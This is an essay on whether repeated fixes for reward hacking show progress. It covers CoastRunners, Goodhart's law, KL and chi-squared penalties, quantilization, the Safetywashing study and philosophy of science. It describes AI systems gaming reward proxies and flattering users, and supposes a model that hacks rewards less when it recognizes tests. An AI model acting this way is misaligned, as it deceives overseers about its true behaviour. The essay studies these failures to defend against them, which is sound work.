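# Does the repeated rediscovery of fixes for proxy optimization show progress or a stalled field?

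## The problem that keeps being solved again

Proxy optimization means training or steering an AI system by a measurable score, the proxy, that stands in for what its designers want, the true objective. The two often agree at first, but when they diverge, the system can keep raising its score in ways that do not serve the true objective. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The standard example comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect racing ability.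 The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Clark and Amodei listed some possible remedies: imitating human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's play, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. They warned that with the last of these, a neural network that computes the reward might assign high values to outcomes that match no reasonable goal, and an agent could then seek out those outcomes.

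Since 2015, researchers have repeatedly proposed another kind of remedy, which is to start from behaviour that people already trust and limit how far optimization can move the system away from it. Versions have appeared under many names, and new ones are still appearing in 2026. This repetition may mean that knowledge has accumulated over the decade, or that the field has kept solving the same problem.

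Researchers have described the boat incident in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treated it as a gap between observed and true reward. The two match on most routes, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. DeepMind (2020) attributed the circling to reward shaping, which rewards an agent for intermediate steps and can change which behaviour is optimal.

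Besides redescribing the problem, Everitt and colleagues proved a limit on what any agent can achieve when its designers assume nothing about where the observed reward goes wrong. Suppose every true reward lies between 0 and 1. For any such world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, while the errors shift so that the agent observes the same numbers. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Every agent's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. This means that a remedy for reward hacking needs some assumption that ties the proxy to the true objective. Limits on how far an agent can move from trusted behaviour assume that the proxy is reasonably accurate, or at least does little harm, close to that behaviour.

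A policy is a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability, and the base policy is the trusted one from which optimization starts. For a chatbot, the base policy is usually a language model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with that model. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

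The reward model is a proxy trained on human comparisons of only a small sample of the answers a language model could give. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the policy can drift toward answers that those comparisons don't cover, where the reward model is inaccurate. Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in the reward model's score lower the true quality of the answers.

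### Why selecting on a proxy selects for its errors

A simple equation captures much of the difficulty. In the notation of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the proxy U is the sum of the true objective V and an error X:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose a question has nine possible answers. Each has a true value of 1, 2 or 3 and an error of −3, 0 or +3, and each combination occurs once. The cells show the proxy score U.

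| | X = −3 | X = 0 | X = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V = 1** | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| **V = 2** | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| **V = 3** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

An optimizer that keeps the three highest-scoring answers selects the whole right-hand column, with scores of 4, 5 and 6. The average proxy score rises from 2 to 5, but the average true value stays at 2, so the entire gain is error. If the errors shrink to −0.3, 0 and +0.3, the top three answers are the ones with a true value of 3. How well selection works depends on how widely the errors spread compared with the true values.

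Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general version of this arithmetic. When V and X are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, the expected true value of an output with proxy score u is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error has four times the variance of the true objective, an output that scores 5 has an expected true value of 1 and an expected error of 4, so the score is badly inflated. Under these assumptions, a higher score still always predicts a higher true value, so harder optimization wastes effort but does no damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the true objective rose and then fell. They concluded that the error must have a different distribution or that some other mechanism must be involved. The assumptions fail in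 CoastRunners, for example, because the true value and the error are far from independent. The error is large exactly where the boat has stopped racing.

### Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart made it in a paper on British monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure a bank had targeted. Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and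 no deeper analysis.

Other writers turned the remark into a general rule. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Most people now quote the wording from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

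Goodhart was probably not the first to notice the effect either. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska mention a perhaps apocryphal 1950s Soviet cartoon about a nail factory that met a production target set in tons by making one enormous nail. Attempts to express the law mathematically began only in recent years, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

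*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) helped make the problem more precise by expanding an earlier list by Garrabrant and distinguishing four ways a proxy can fail. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the person relying on the metric intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the metric, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

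The table of nine answers is a case of regressional Goodhart, and the lagoon best fits the extremal type. The two types call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional type as seemingly the easiest to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount its scores. The extremal type is harder to anticipate from ordinary cases because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. *Embedded Agency* also gives the intuition for limiting how far a policy moves, which is that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and optimizing too hard leaves the typical range. To use that intuition, researchers need a way to measure the distance.

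### Measuring distance from the base policy

Most of the measures start from the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an output is under the optimized policy than under the base policy. Write π for the optimized policy, π₀ for the base policy and y for an output. The density ratio is

$$r(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of this ratio, taken over outputs of the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio over outputs of the base policy. Because the ratio always averages 1 under the base policy, the two formulas are

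$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log r], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[(r-1)^2\right]$$

Suppose a model can give only two answers, an honest one and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The base policy gives the honest answer 90 percent of the time and the exploit 10 percent. After optimization, the policy gives each answer 50 percent of the time. The density ratios are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the honest answer and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the exploit. The KL divergence is 0.5 × log 0.56 + 0.5 × log 5, or about 0.51 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 0.9 × (0.56 − 1)² + 0.1 × (5 − 1)², or about 1.78.

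An exploit could be so strange that the base policy produces it once in a million answers, and optimization could raise that rate to one in twenty.

| | Exploit, base policy | Exploit, optimized policy | Density ratio of exploit | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar exploit | 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.51 nats | 1.78 |
| Very rare exploit | 0.0001% | 5% | 50,000 | 0.49 nats | about 2,500 |

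The two policies have moved about equally far in KL divergence, and a limit of 0.6 nats would allow both. A chi-squared divergence limit of 2 would allow the first but rule out the second by a wide margin. KL divergence takes the logarithm of the probability ratio, which shrinks a ratio of 50,000 to about 10.8, whereas chi-squared divergence squares it. Much of the later argument over which measure to use depends on this difference.

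The same quantities also appear under other names. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of data, use a "coverage coefficient", which Huang and colleagues define as the average density ratio under the optimized policy. This equals the chi-squared divergence plus one, so it is 2.78 for the familiar exploit. A reader who knew only one of the two literatures could easily miss the connection.

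### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the field has made cumulative progress since 2015. Researchers began with an informal worry about systems that optimize for scores. They have since proved theorems about when a limit on distance works, measured how optimization degrades quality, and found reasons to prefer one distance measure over another. Recent papers build explicitly on earlier work. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) treats KL divergence as a special case of a larger family of measures and analyses the whole family. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from a definition of reward hacking introduced in *Correlated Proxies* (2024).

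On the other reading, the field has stalled. The basic advice, to stay near the base policy, has barely changed, and much of the literature restates it with a different distance measure. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues proved that the harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how often extreme errors occur, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) proved a closely related result the same year. Practice has changed even less than theory. The current text of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still rely on KL divergence from a reference policy, and that many other techniques appeared but were dropped in the next round of models.

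Some of this evidence fits either reading. Two proofs of similar results may be useful confirmation or wasted effort, and the long life of KL divergence may reflect a sound early choice or a failure to improve on it. Telling these apart requires a look at what each proposal added when it appeared. Six cases cover the main line of work:

- Quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of trusted behaviour instead of taking the single best-scoring action.
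- The KL penalty, which subtracts an amount proportional to the KL divergence from the reward, along with later proofs that this protection can fail.
- Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
- Chi-squared regularization, which penalizes chi-squared divergence in place of, or alongside, KL divergence.
- Methods that trust the reward model less where its predictions are uncertain.
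- Verifiable rewards, such as unit tests and known answers, which replace the reward model with an automatic check and so change the proxy itself.

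## What would count as progress

When several researchers find the same fix for proxy optimization, it is only weak evidence about whether the field is progressing, because scientists duplicate one another's discoveries in both thriving and neglected fields. The number of rediscoveries is hard to interpret without knowing what each one added.

### Multiple discovery in healthy sciences

The American sociologist Robert Merton made the best-known case for this in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. A multiple is a discovery that two or more scientists make independently, and a singleton is one that only a single scientist makes. Merton thought that every discovery is in principle a multiple, so singletons need special explanation, even though people tend to treat multiples as the curiosities. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work,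 gives one of his examples: many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. An apparent singleton may also be a multiple that was cut short when one scientist published before the others finished. As the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, Merton saw evidence of this in how much scientists worry about priority, because they behave as if someone else is about to make the same discovery.

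In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases of independent discovery. Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that people draw up such lists to show that once a discovery lies close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to have the idea at about the same time. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 percent had led to strenuous fights over priority, compared with 33 percent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggested that scientists had perhaps come to expect others to make the same discoveries.

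A list of this kind contains only the multiples that someone noticed, so it cannot show what share of all discoveries are multiples. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tried a more systematic method on citation data from over 40 million journal articles. It identified 12,564 influential papers that later researchers tend to cite without also citing the older work behind them. When several of these papers had displaced the same older work, it counted them as a multiple. Merton had expected the number of discoverers per discovery to follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent chance events produce. The data had a much longer tail, with some older works displaced by many papers. The paper concluded that Merton's formula was wrong but his main claim held.

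But their measure is rough. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that one missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other, and that the index can completely hide a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other. Two papers can also displace the same predecessor without having found the same thing.

Mathematics is a closer comparison, since much of the work on proxy optimization consists of theorems. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) collects many cases. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved a founding theorem about which problems are hard for computers, and Leonid Levin, in Moscow, proved something roughly equivalent at about the same time. Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619, and at least three people classified them again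 between 1887 and 1907.

### When repetition is a bad sign

The opposite worry is that when a field's results are forgotten, researchers waste effort finding them again. Merton quotes the followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who warned in 1828 that without an inventory of discoveries, isolated scientists risked repeating experiments others had already done.

Merton thought people were too quick to call duplication wasteful. Funding one team instead of five to work on a hard problem lowers the chance that anyone solves it. Independent results also help confirm each other, although scientists have sometimes made the same mistake independently. And a published discovery often goes unnoticed, so that other scientists begin to use it only after someone finds it again.

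In one of Whitty's cases, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. Mathematicians had overlooked Jordan's version for a century, and Peter Cameron suggests that they had little use for it until a much larger result, the classification of finite simple groups, gave them one. In that case, forgetting it probably did very little harm.

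Merton found a more worrying pattern in his own subject, the study of multiple discoveries. For at least a century and a half, people had been noticing such discoveries, making short lists of them and drawing the same moral. He wrote that the idea had remained static, "as though it were permanently condemned to repetition without extension". He considered two innocent explanations, that there was nothing left to say and that the topic was trivial, and rejected both. Although Merton regarded duplicate discovery as normal, he could still recognize a stalled field by asking whether anyone had extended the idea. Applying his approach to proxy optimization requires defining what counts as an extension.

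### Four accounts of scientific progress

Science can progress even when its new theories are false, as Dellsén explains in *Scientific Progress*, a survey of the philosophical debate. Thomson's model of the atom improved on Dalton's, Rutherford's on Thomson's, and Bohr's on Rutherford's, yet all four were strictly speaking false. Philosophers have therefore looked for accounts of progress that don't require the new theory to be true.

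Larry Laudan argued that science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer unsolved. These problems can be empirical, such as why the true objective rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, or conceptual, such as a conflict between two theories. By this standard, a new penalty is progress if it solves a problem of either kind without creating a worse one.

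Alexander Bird objected that Laudan lets researchers decide for themselves what counts as a problem and as a solution. The medieval scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory that explained how it did so would have solved a problem for Oresme, but it would hardly have been progress. Laudan had left truth out on purpose, however. He argued in 1981 that nobody has direct access to it, so nobody can apply a standard that depends on it. Researchers who study proxy optimization rarely observe the true objective, so they need standards they can apply without it. But a team that checks its remedy with a second reward model may be in Oresme's position if both reward models have the same flaw. Laudan's account also allows an easy kind of progress because, as *The Noetic Approach* notes, a field can shorten its list of unsolved problems by downgrading the ones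 it cannot solve.

Bird held that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, which requires claims that are true, that scientists believe, and that evidence or argument justifies. Correct proofs and careful measurements qualify. A second proof of a known theorem adds little unless people had reason to doubt the first or had forgotten it. The history of the atom is the main difficulty for Bird's view, because earlier theories of the atom were false, and nobody can know a false theory. He replied that a false theory usually implies some weaker claim that is true, and that knowledge of these weaker claims can grow. For example, the model with normally distributed errors does not fit the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but it correctly implies that selecting on a noisy score tends to inflate the score.

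Dellsén defines progress as greater understanding, meaning that scientists can correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before. Knowledge that adds no understanding does not count. For example, births outside Berlin's city hospitals rose along with the number of storks around the city, and someone who learned this would know something new but understand nothing better. A finding that one penalty happened to do better than another in five training runs may be knowledge of the same sort. Dellsén does count understanding that falls short of knowledge, such as Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, which relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative.

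One objection to this is that a lucky guess would count as progress. The French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of "N-rays" on the basis of unreliable observations. Bird thinks that even if N-rays had turned out to exist, it would be wrong to credit Blondlot with progress. Dellsén replies that people hesitate in such cases because they disapprove of the scientist's methods, and that one can fault the methods while accepting that science moved forward. This reply is reasonable for judging past work but less useful for judging recent work, because nobody yet knows which of the unsupported explanations are correct.

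Imre Lakatos was one of an earlier group of philosophers who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, turned from the finished products of science to how science changes. He assessed whole research programmes, each with a core idea that its supporters refuse to give up and surrounding assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme progresses if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It degenerates if the adjustments only accommodate facts that were already known. In work on proxy optimization, the core idea is to stay near the base policy, and the choice of distance measure is one of the adjustable assumptions. On this view, replacing KL divergence after a failure would be a bad sign unless the new measure also led to new predictions.

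Critics asked what makes a prediction new. In 1915, general relativity accounted for a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and Einstein seems to deserve some credit for that. The philosopher Elie Zahar proposed, and Lakatos accepted, that a fact is new for a theory if the theorist did not design the theory to fit it. The same rule works for training curves. A formula fitted to ten measurements of overoptimization gets some credit for correctly predicting an eleventh on a larger model, but none for matching the original ten.

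### Six tests

There is no need to choose among these philosophers, because each of them suggests something to look for in a piece of research. Merton's remark about extension suggests one more. Together they give six tests of whether a result is progress:

1. It provides a guarantee under weaker assumptions than before, or a tighter bound under the same assumptions.
2. It explains a failure that earlier work left unexplained.
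3. It leads to a prediction that measurement then confirms.
4. It recovers earlier results as special cases.
5. It reduces reward hacking in systems that people use.
6. Later work builds on it.

Each test compares the result with what others had already published, whether or not the researchers knew about it. An independent rediscovery may therefore be impressive and still add nothing. A restatement puts an existing result in new terms without adding a guarantee, an explanation or a measurement, so it fails the first three tests by definition.

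The test of guarantees needs some care, and a small example shows why. Suppose that a reward model's error on any answer always lies between −b and b, and that training raises the average proxy score by g. The proxy is the sum of the true value V and the error. The average error can rise by at most 2b, so the change in the average true value satisfies

$$\Delta V \ge g - 2b$$

If scores run from 0 to 10, training adds 5 points and b is 1, the true value rises by at least 3 points. Suppose a second researcher proves the same inequality while assuming only that no error is above b and that errors average at least −b under the base policy. Individual answers could then have very large negative errors. This theorem covers more reward models, so it passes. A third researcher keeps the original limits on the error, adds the assumption that errors average zero under the base policy, and proves that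 ΔV is at least g − b, or 4 points. This bound is tighter but needs an extra assumption, so the result passes only with a further argument that real reward models meet that assumption.

Recovering earlier results can also be too easy to count as progress. Anyone can define a large family of penalties that includes the KL penalty. The definition becomes useful when a theorem about the whole family implies the known result about KL divergence at full strength, so researchers no longer need a separate proof.

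Whether later work builds on a result depends partly on luck and timing. The O'Nan–Scott theorem would pass this test easily, but Jordan's earlier version would have failed it for a hundred years. Citations are also an imperfect guide, because people can use an idea without citing its source, particularly when it comes from a community that publishes elsewhere. A later proof or experiment that would not work without the earlier result is better evidence.

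The tests can also conflict. Suppose a theorist proves the inequality above under the weaker assumption, the old theorem follows as a special case, and two other theorists use the proof in their own work. But the reward models that companies use have errors of up to 6 points, so for a gain of 5 points the theorem guarantees only that true quality will not fall by more than 7 points, and no company changes anything. Suppose also that in the same year an engineer finds that stopping training after 2,000 steps instead of 10,000 cuts the share of a chatbot's answers that exploit the reward model from 8 percent to 3 percent in ordinary use. The engineer doesn't know why this works, and the right number of steps may be different for the next model.

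| Test | Theorist's proof | Engineer's early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Better guarantee | Pass | Fail |
| 2. Failure explained | Fail | Fail |
| 3. Prediction confirmed | Fail | Fail |
| 4. Earlier results recovered | Pass | Fail |
| 5. Less reward hacking in use | Fail | Pass |
| 6. Later work builds on it | Pass | Fail |

The theorist passes three tests and the engineer passes one, but only the engineer has helped the people who use the chatbot. Laudan would credit the engineer with solving a recognized problem. Bird could credit both, since each has added to what people know. Dellsén and Lakatos would probably want more from either. If a third person used the proof to explain why early stopping helps, and then correctly predicted the best stopping point for the next model, the two results would be worth far more combined than separately. A better way to judge a field than counting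 passes is therefore to ask whether results that pass the mathematical tests ever lead to results that pass the tests of prediction and use.

### Why falling rates of reward hacking can mislead

The fifth test looks like the most important, because the purpose of the whole effort is to reduce reward hacking. But its results are easy to misread. Developers change many things between one model and the next, so a lower rate of reward hacking may have nothing to do with the remedy they added.

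Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied a general form of this problem. They combined several dozen language models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score for each model. This score measured the dimension along which the models differed most, which for chat models accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in test scores. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, each scored so that higher means safer.

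| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
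| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability. For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. A developer could raise its scores on those safety benchmarks by training a larger model and then present this as a safety advance, which they call safetywashing.

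These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but two of the results are directly relevant to reward hacking. MT-Bench is designed to reflect human preferences, which reward models also try to predict. If a new RLHF method is reported with a higher MT-Bench score, the gain may therefore come only from a better underlying model. Sycophancy is close to reward hacking, since a model that flatters people can earn high ratings without being useful, and it got worse as models became more capable. So a better model can make a worthless fix look effective because it is better at doing tasks honestly, or hide the benefit of a useful fix because it is better at finding exploits.

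It helps to test a remedy on a single model, so that differences in capability between models don't distort the comparison. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration with accuracy. It may be suitable for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but across different language models its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, compared with only 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone. For reward hacking, researchers can take the same precaution by training the same base policy with and without the remedy and comparing the results. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such rules for long, because in image recognition, they say, researchers started with metrics that controlled for capability and later drifted away from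 them. They would prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design.

They also drew the broader conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research and that measurement should replace it. That would leave little room for the tests of guarantees and explanations. But a measurement covers only the models and the amount of optimization already tried, while a theorem can also cover stronger optimization, the situation that worries people most, provided its assumptions still hold.

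Measurements can also mislead because models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model exploits flaws in its reward in 20 percent of ordinary tasks, but in only 2 percent of tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 11 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 90 percent of the tests, they will measure 3.8 percent. The measured rate will have fallen by about two-thirds, although the rate in ordinary use is still 20 percent.

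Training the same base policy with and without the remedy does not fully solve this, because the remedy could affect how the model treats tests. If a developer penalizes exploits on training tasks that resemble the evaluation, the model may learn to avoid exploits in general or only in tasks of that kind. Records of ordinary use are better evidence, but someone has to decide which answers were exploits, which is difficult because the most successful exploits look like good work.

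## Quantilization: sampling from the best of trusted behaviour

A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a trusted agent might do. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and wrote it up for a workshop in early 2016. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) calls it the first formal proposal for dealing with systems that exploit flaws in their scores.

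MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market. If it maximizes only profit, it may crash the market, because a crash does not lower its score.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base policy, a proxy score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It makes a decision in four steps:

1. List the actions the base policy might take, with their probabilities.
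2. Rank the actions by expected proxy score.
3. Start at the top and keep actions until their probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, keep only part of its probability.
4. Divide the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and draw an action at random from the result.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action the base policy could take.

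Suppose the base policy is a model of human traders, and the proxy is profit in thousands of dollars. Very rarely, a trader sets off a crash and profits from it.

| Action | Profit | Base policy | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set off a crash | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Brilliant trade | 20 | 4.99% | 49.9% |
| Sound trade | 10 | 20% | 50% |
| Ordinary trade | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Bad trade | −5 | 25% | 0% |

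The quantilizer samples from the top tenth of the base policy's behaviour, which contains all of the crashes, all of the brilliant trades and a quarter of the sound ones. Expected profit rises from 2.8 under the base policy to 16.0 under the quantilizer. A maximizer would crash the market every time, for a profit of 1,000.

### The guarantee

Step 4 never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q, so the density ratio never exceeds 1/q. Let c(y) be the harm that action y does and the proxy leaves out, and suppose this harm is never negative. Writing π₀ for the base policy and π_q for the quantilizer,

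$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the base policy's. If a crash does 10,000 units of damage, the expected harm is 1 for the base policy, 10 for the quantilizer and 10,000 for the maximizer. Profit minus harm is then 1.8 for the base policy, 6.0 for the quantilizer and −9,000 for the maximizer. The quantilizer achieves this without being given any information about crashes. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

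The cap on the density ratio also limits KL divergence to log(1/q) and chi-squared divergence to 1/q − 1. For q = 0.1, these limits are 2.3 nats and 9. But a small KL divergence doesn't cap the density ratio, which can still be enormous for a very rare exploit.

Choosing q means trading profit against harm. If the designers know only that the base policy's expected harm is at most 1, they can guarantee a net value of at least the quantilizer's expected profit minus 1/q.

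| q | Expected profit | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 12.4 | 4 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 16.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 29.8 | 100 | −70.2 |

The best choice here is q = 0.25. If the proxy hardly distinguished between actions, q = 1 would be best, because moving away from the base policy would add risk for almost no gain.

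### Why nothing else does better

Taylor also proved that no other policy can improve on this if the designers know only that the harm is never negative and averages at most k under the base policy. Any rival policy raises the probability of some action the most, by a factor of t. If all the harm falls on that action, it can equal k divided by the action's base probability and still average k under the base policy. The rival's expected harm would then be tk. If the rival takes an action that the base policy never takes, its expected harm has no limit.

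So any policy that guarantees an expected harm of at most k/q must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within that cap by raising the density ratio of the highest-scoring action to 1/q, then that of the next highest, and so on until the probability runs out.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, argues that this theorem was the important part of Taylor's work. Many methods, including RLHF with a KL penalty, stay close to a safe policy, but the theorem identifies a situation in which one particular way of staying close is the best possible.

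But in that situation the designer knows almost nothing about the dangers. A designer who knew that crashes were the only danger could forbid them, make the brilliant trade every time and earn 20 with no harm, compared with the 8.4 that the best quantilizer guarantees.

### The same calculation in finance

Finance already used part of this mathematics. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. If a fund loses $5 million on average in the worst 5 percent of years, its conditional value at risk at the 95 percent level is $5 million. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended the theory from smooth loss distributions to general ones, including those where a single outcome has substantial probability.

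There is another way to arrive at the same number. Imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of outcomes to make the expected loss as large as possible, but may not multiply any probability by more than 20. The adversary's best move is to put all the probability on the worst 5 percent of outcomes, so the expected loss becomes the conditional value at risk. The permitted changes form what Rockafellar et al. call a risk envelope. If the proxy score takes the place of the loss, this adversary is a quantilizer with q = 0.05:

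$$\max_{\pi:\; \pi \le \pi_0/q} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;=\; \text{the average of } U \text{ over the top fraction } q \text{ of the base policy}$$

In the trading example, both sides equal 16.0 for q = 0.1. They also match when the cutoff falls in the middle of an outcome, in which case both calculations keep part of that outcome's probability.

Researchers on quantilization seem to have missed the connection. Neither Carey nor Everitt and colleagues, who analysed quantilizers in 2017, cite any work on conditional value at risk. Taylor had solved a maximization problem that finance had solved more than a decade earlier, but his reason for the cap was new. In finance, the altered probabilities are used to measure risk, and nobody acts on them. Taylor showed that an agent that does act on them limits every possible unmeasured harm at once. This guarantee is new, so it counts as progress even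 though finance already had half of the argument.

### Corrupted rewards and sequences of decisions

Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to agents that move between states and observe a reward in each, where some observed rewards are false. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. This replaces the model of human behaviour with a uniform choice among states, so safety depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupted ones.

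The bound follows from a short calculation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most m of the N states are corrupted. Everitt and colleagues also assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass any threshold δ. In the worst case all m corrupted states pass and are worth nothing, so the agent's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

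The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N). If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupted, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step compared with one that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent and one that tries to reason about which rewards are false can both lose almost all the available reward.

Only some kinds of randomness help. If a hundred actions lead to the corrupted state and one leads to a good state, an agent that sometimes acts at random will usually end up in the corrupted one. Sampling from the highest-scoring complete policies can fail in a similar way, because those policies may all collect their reward from the same corrupted state.

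Everitt and colleagues tested the agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, over 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
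|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

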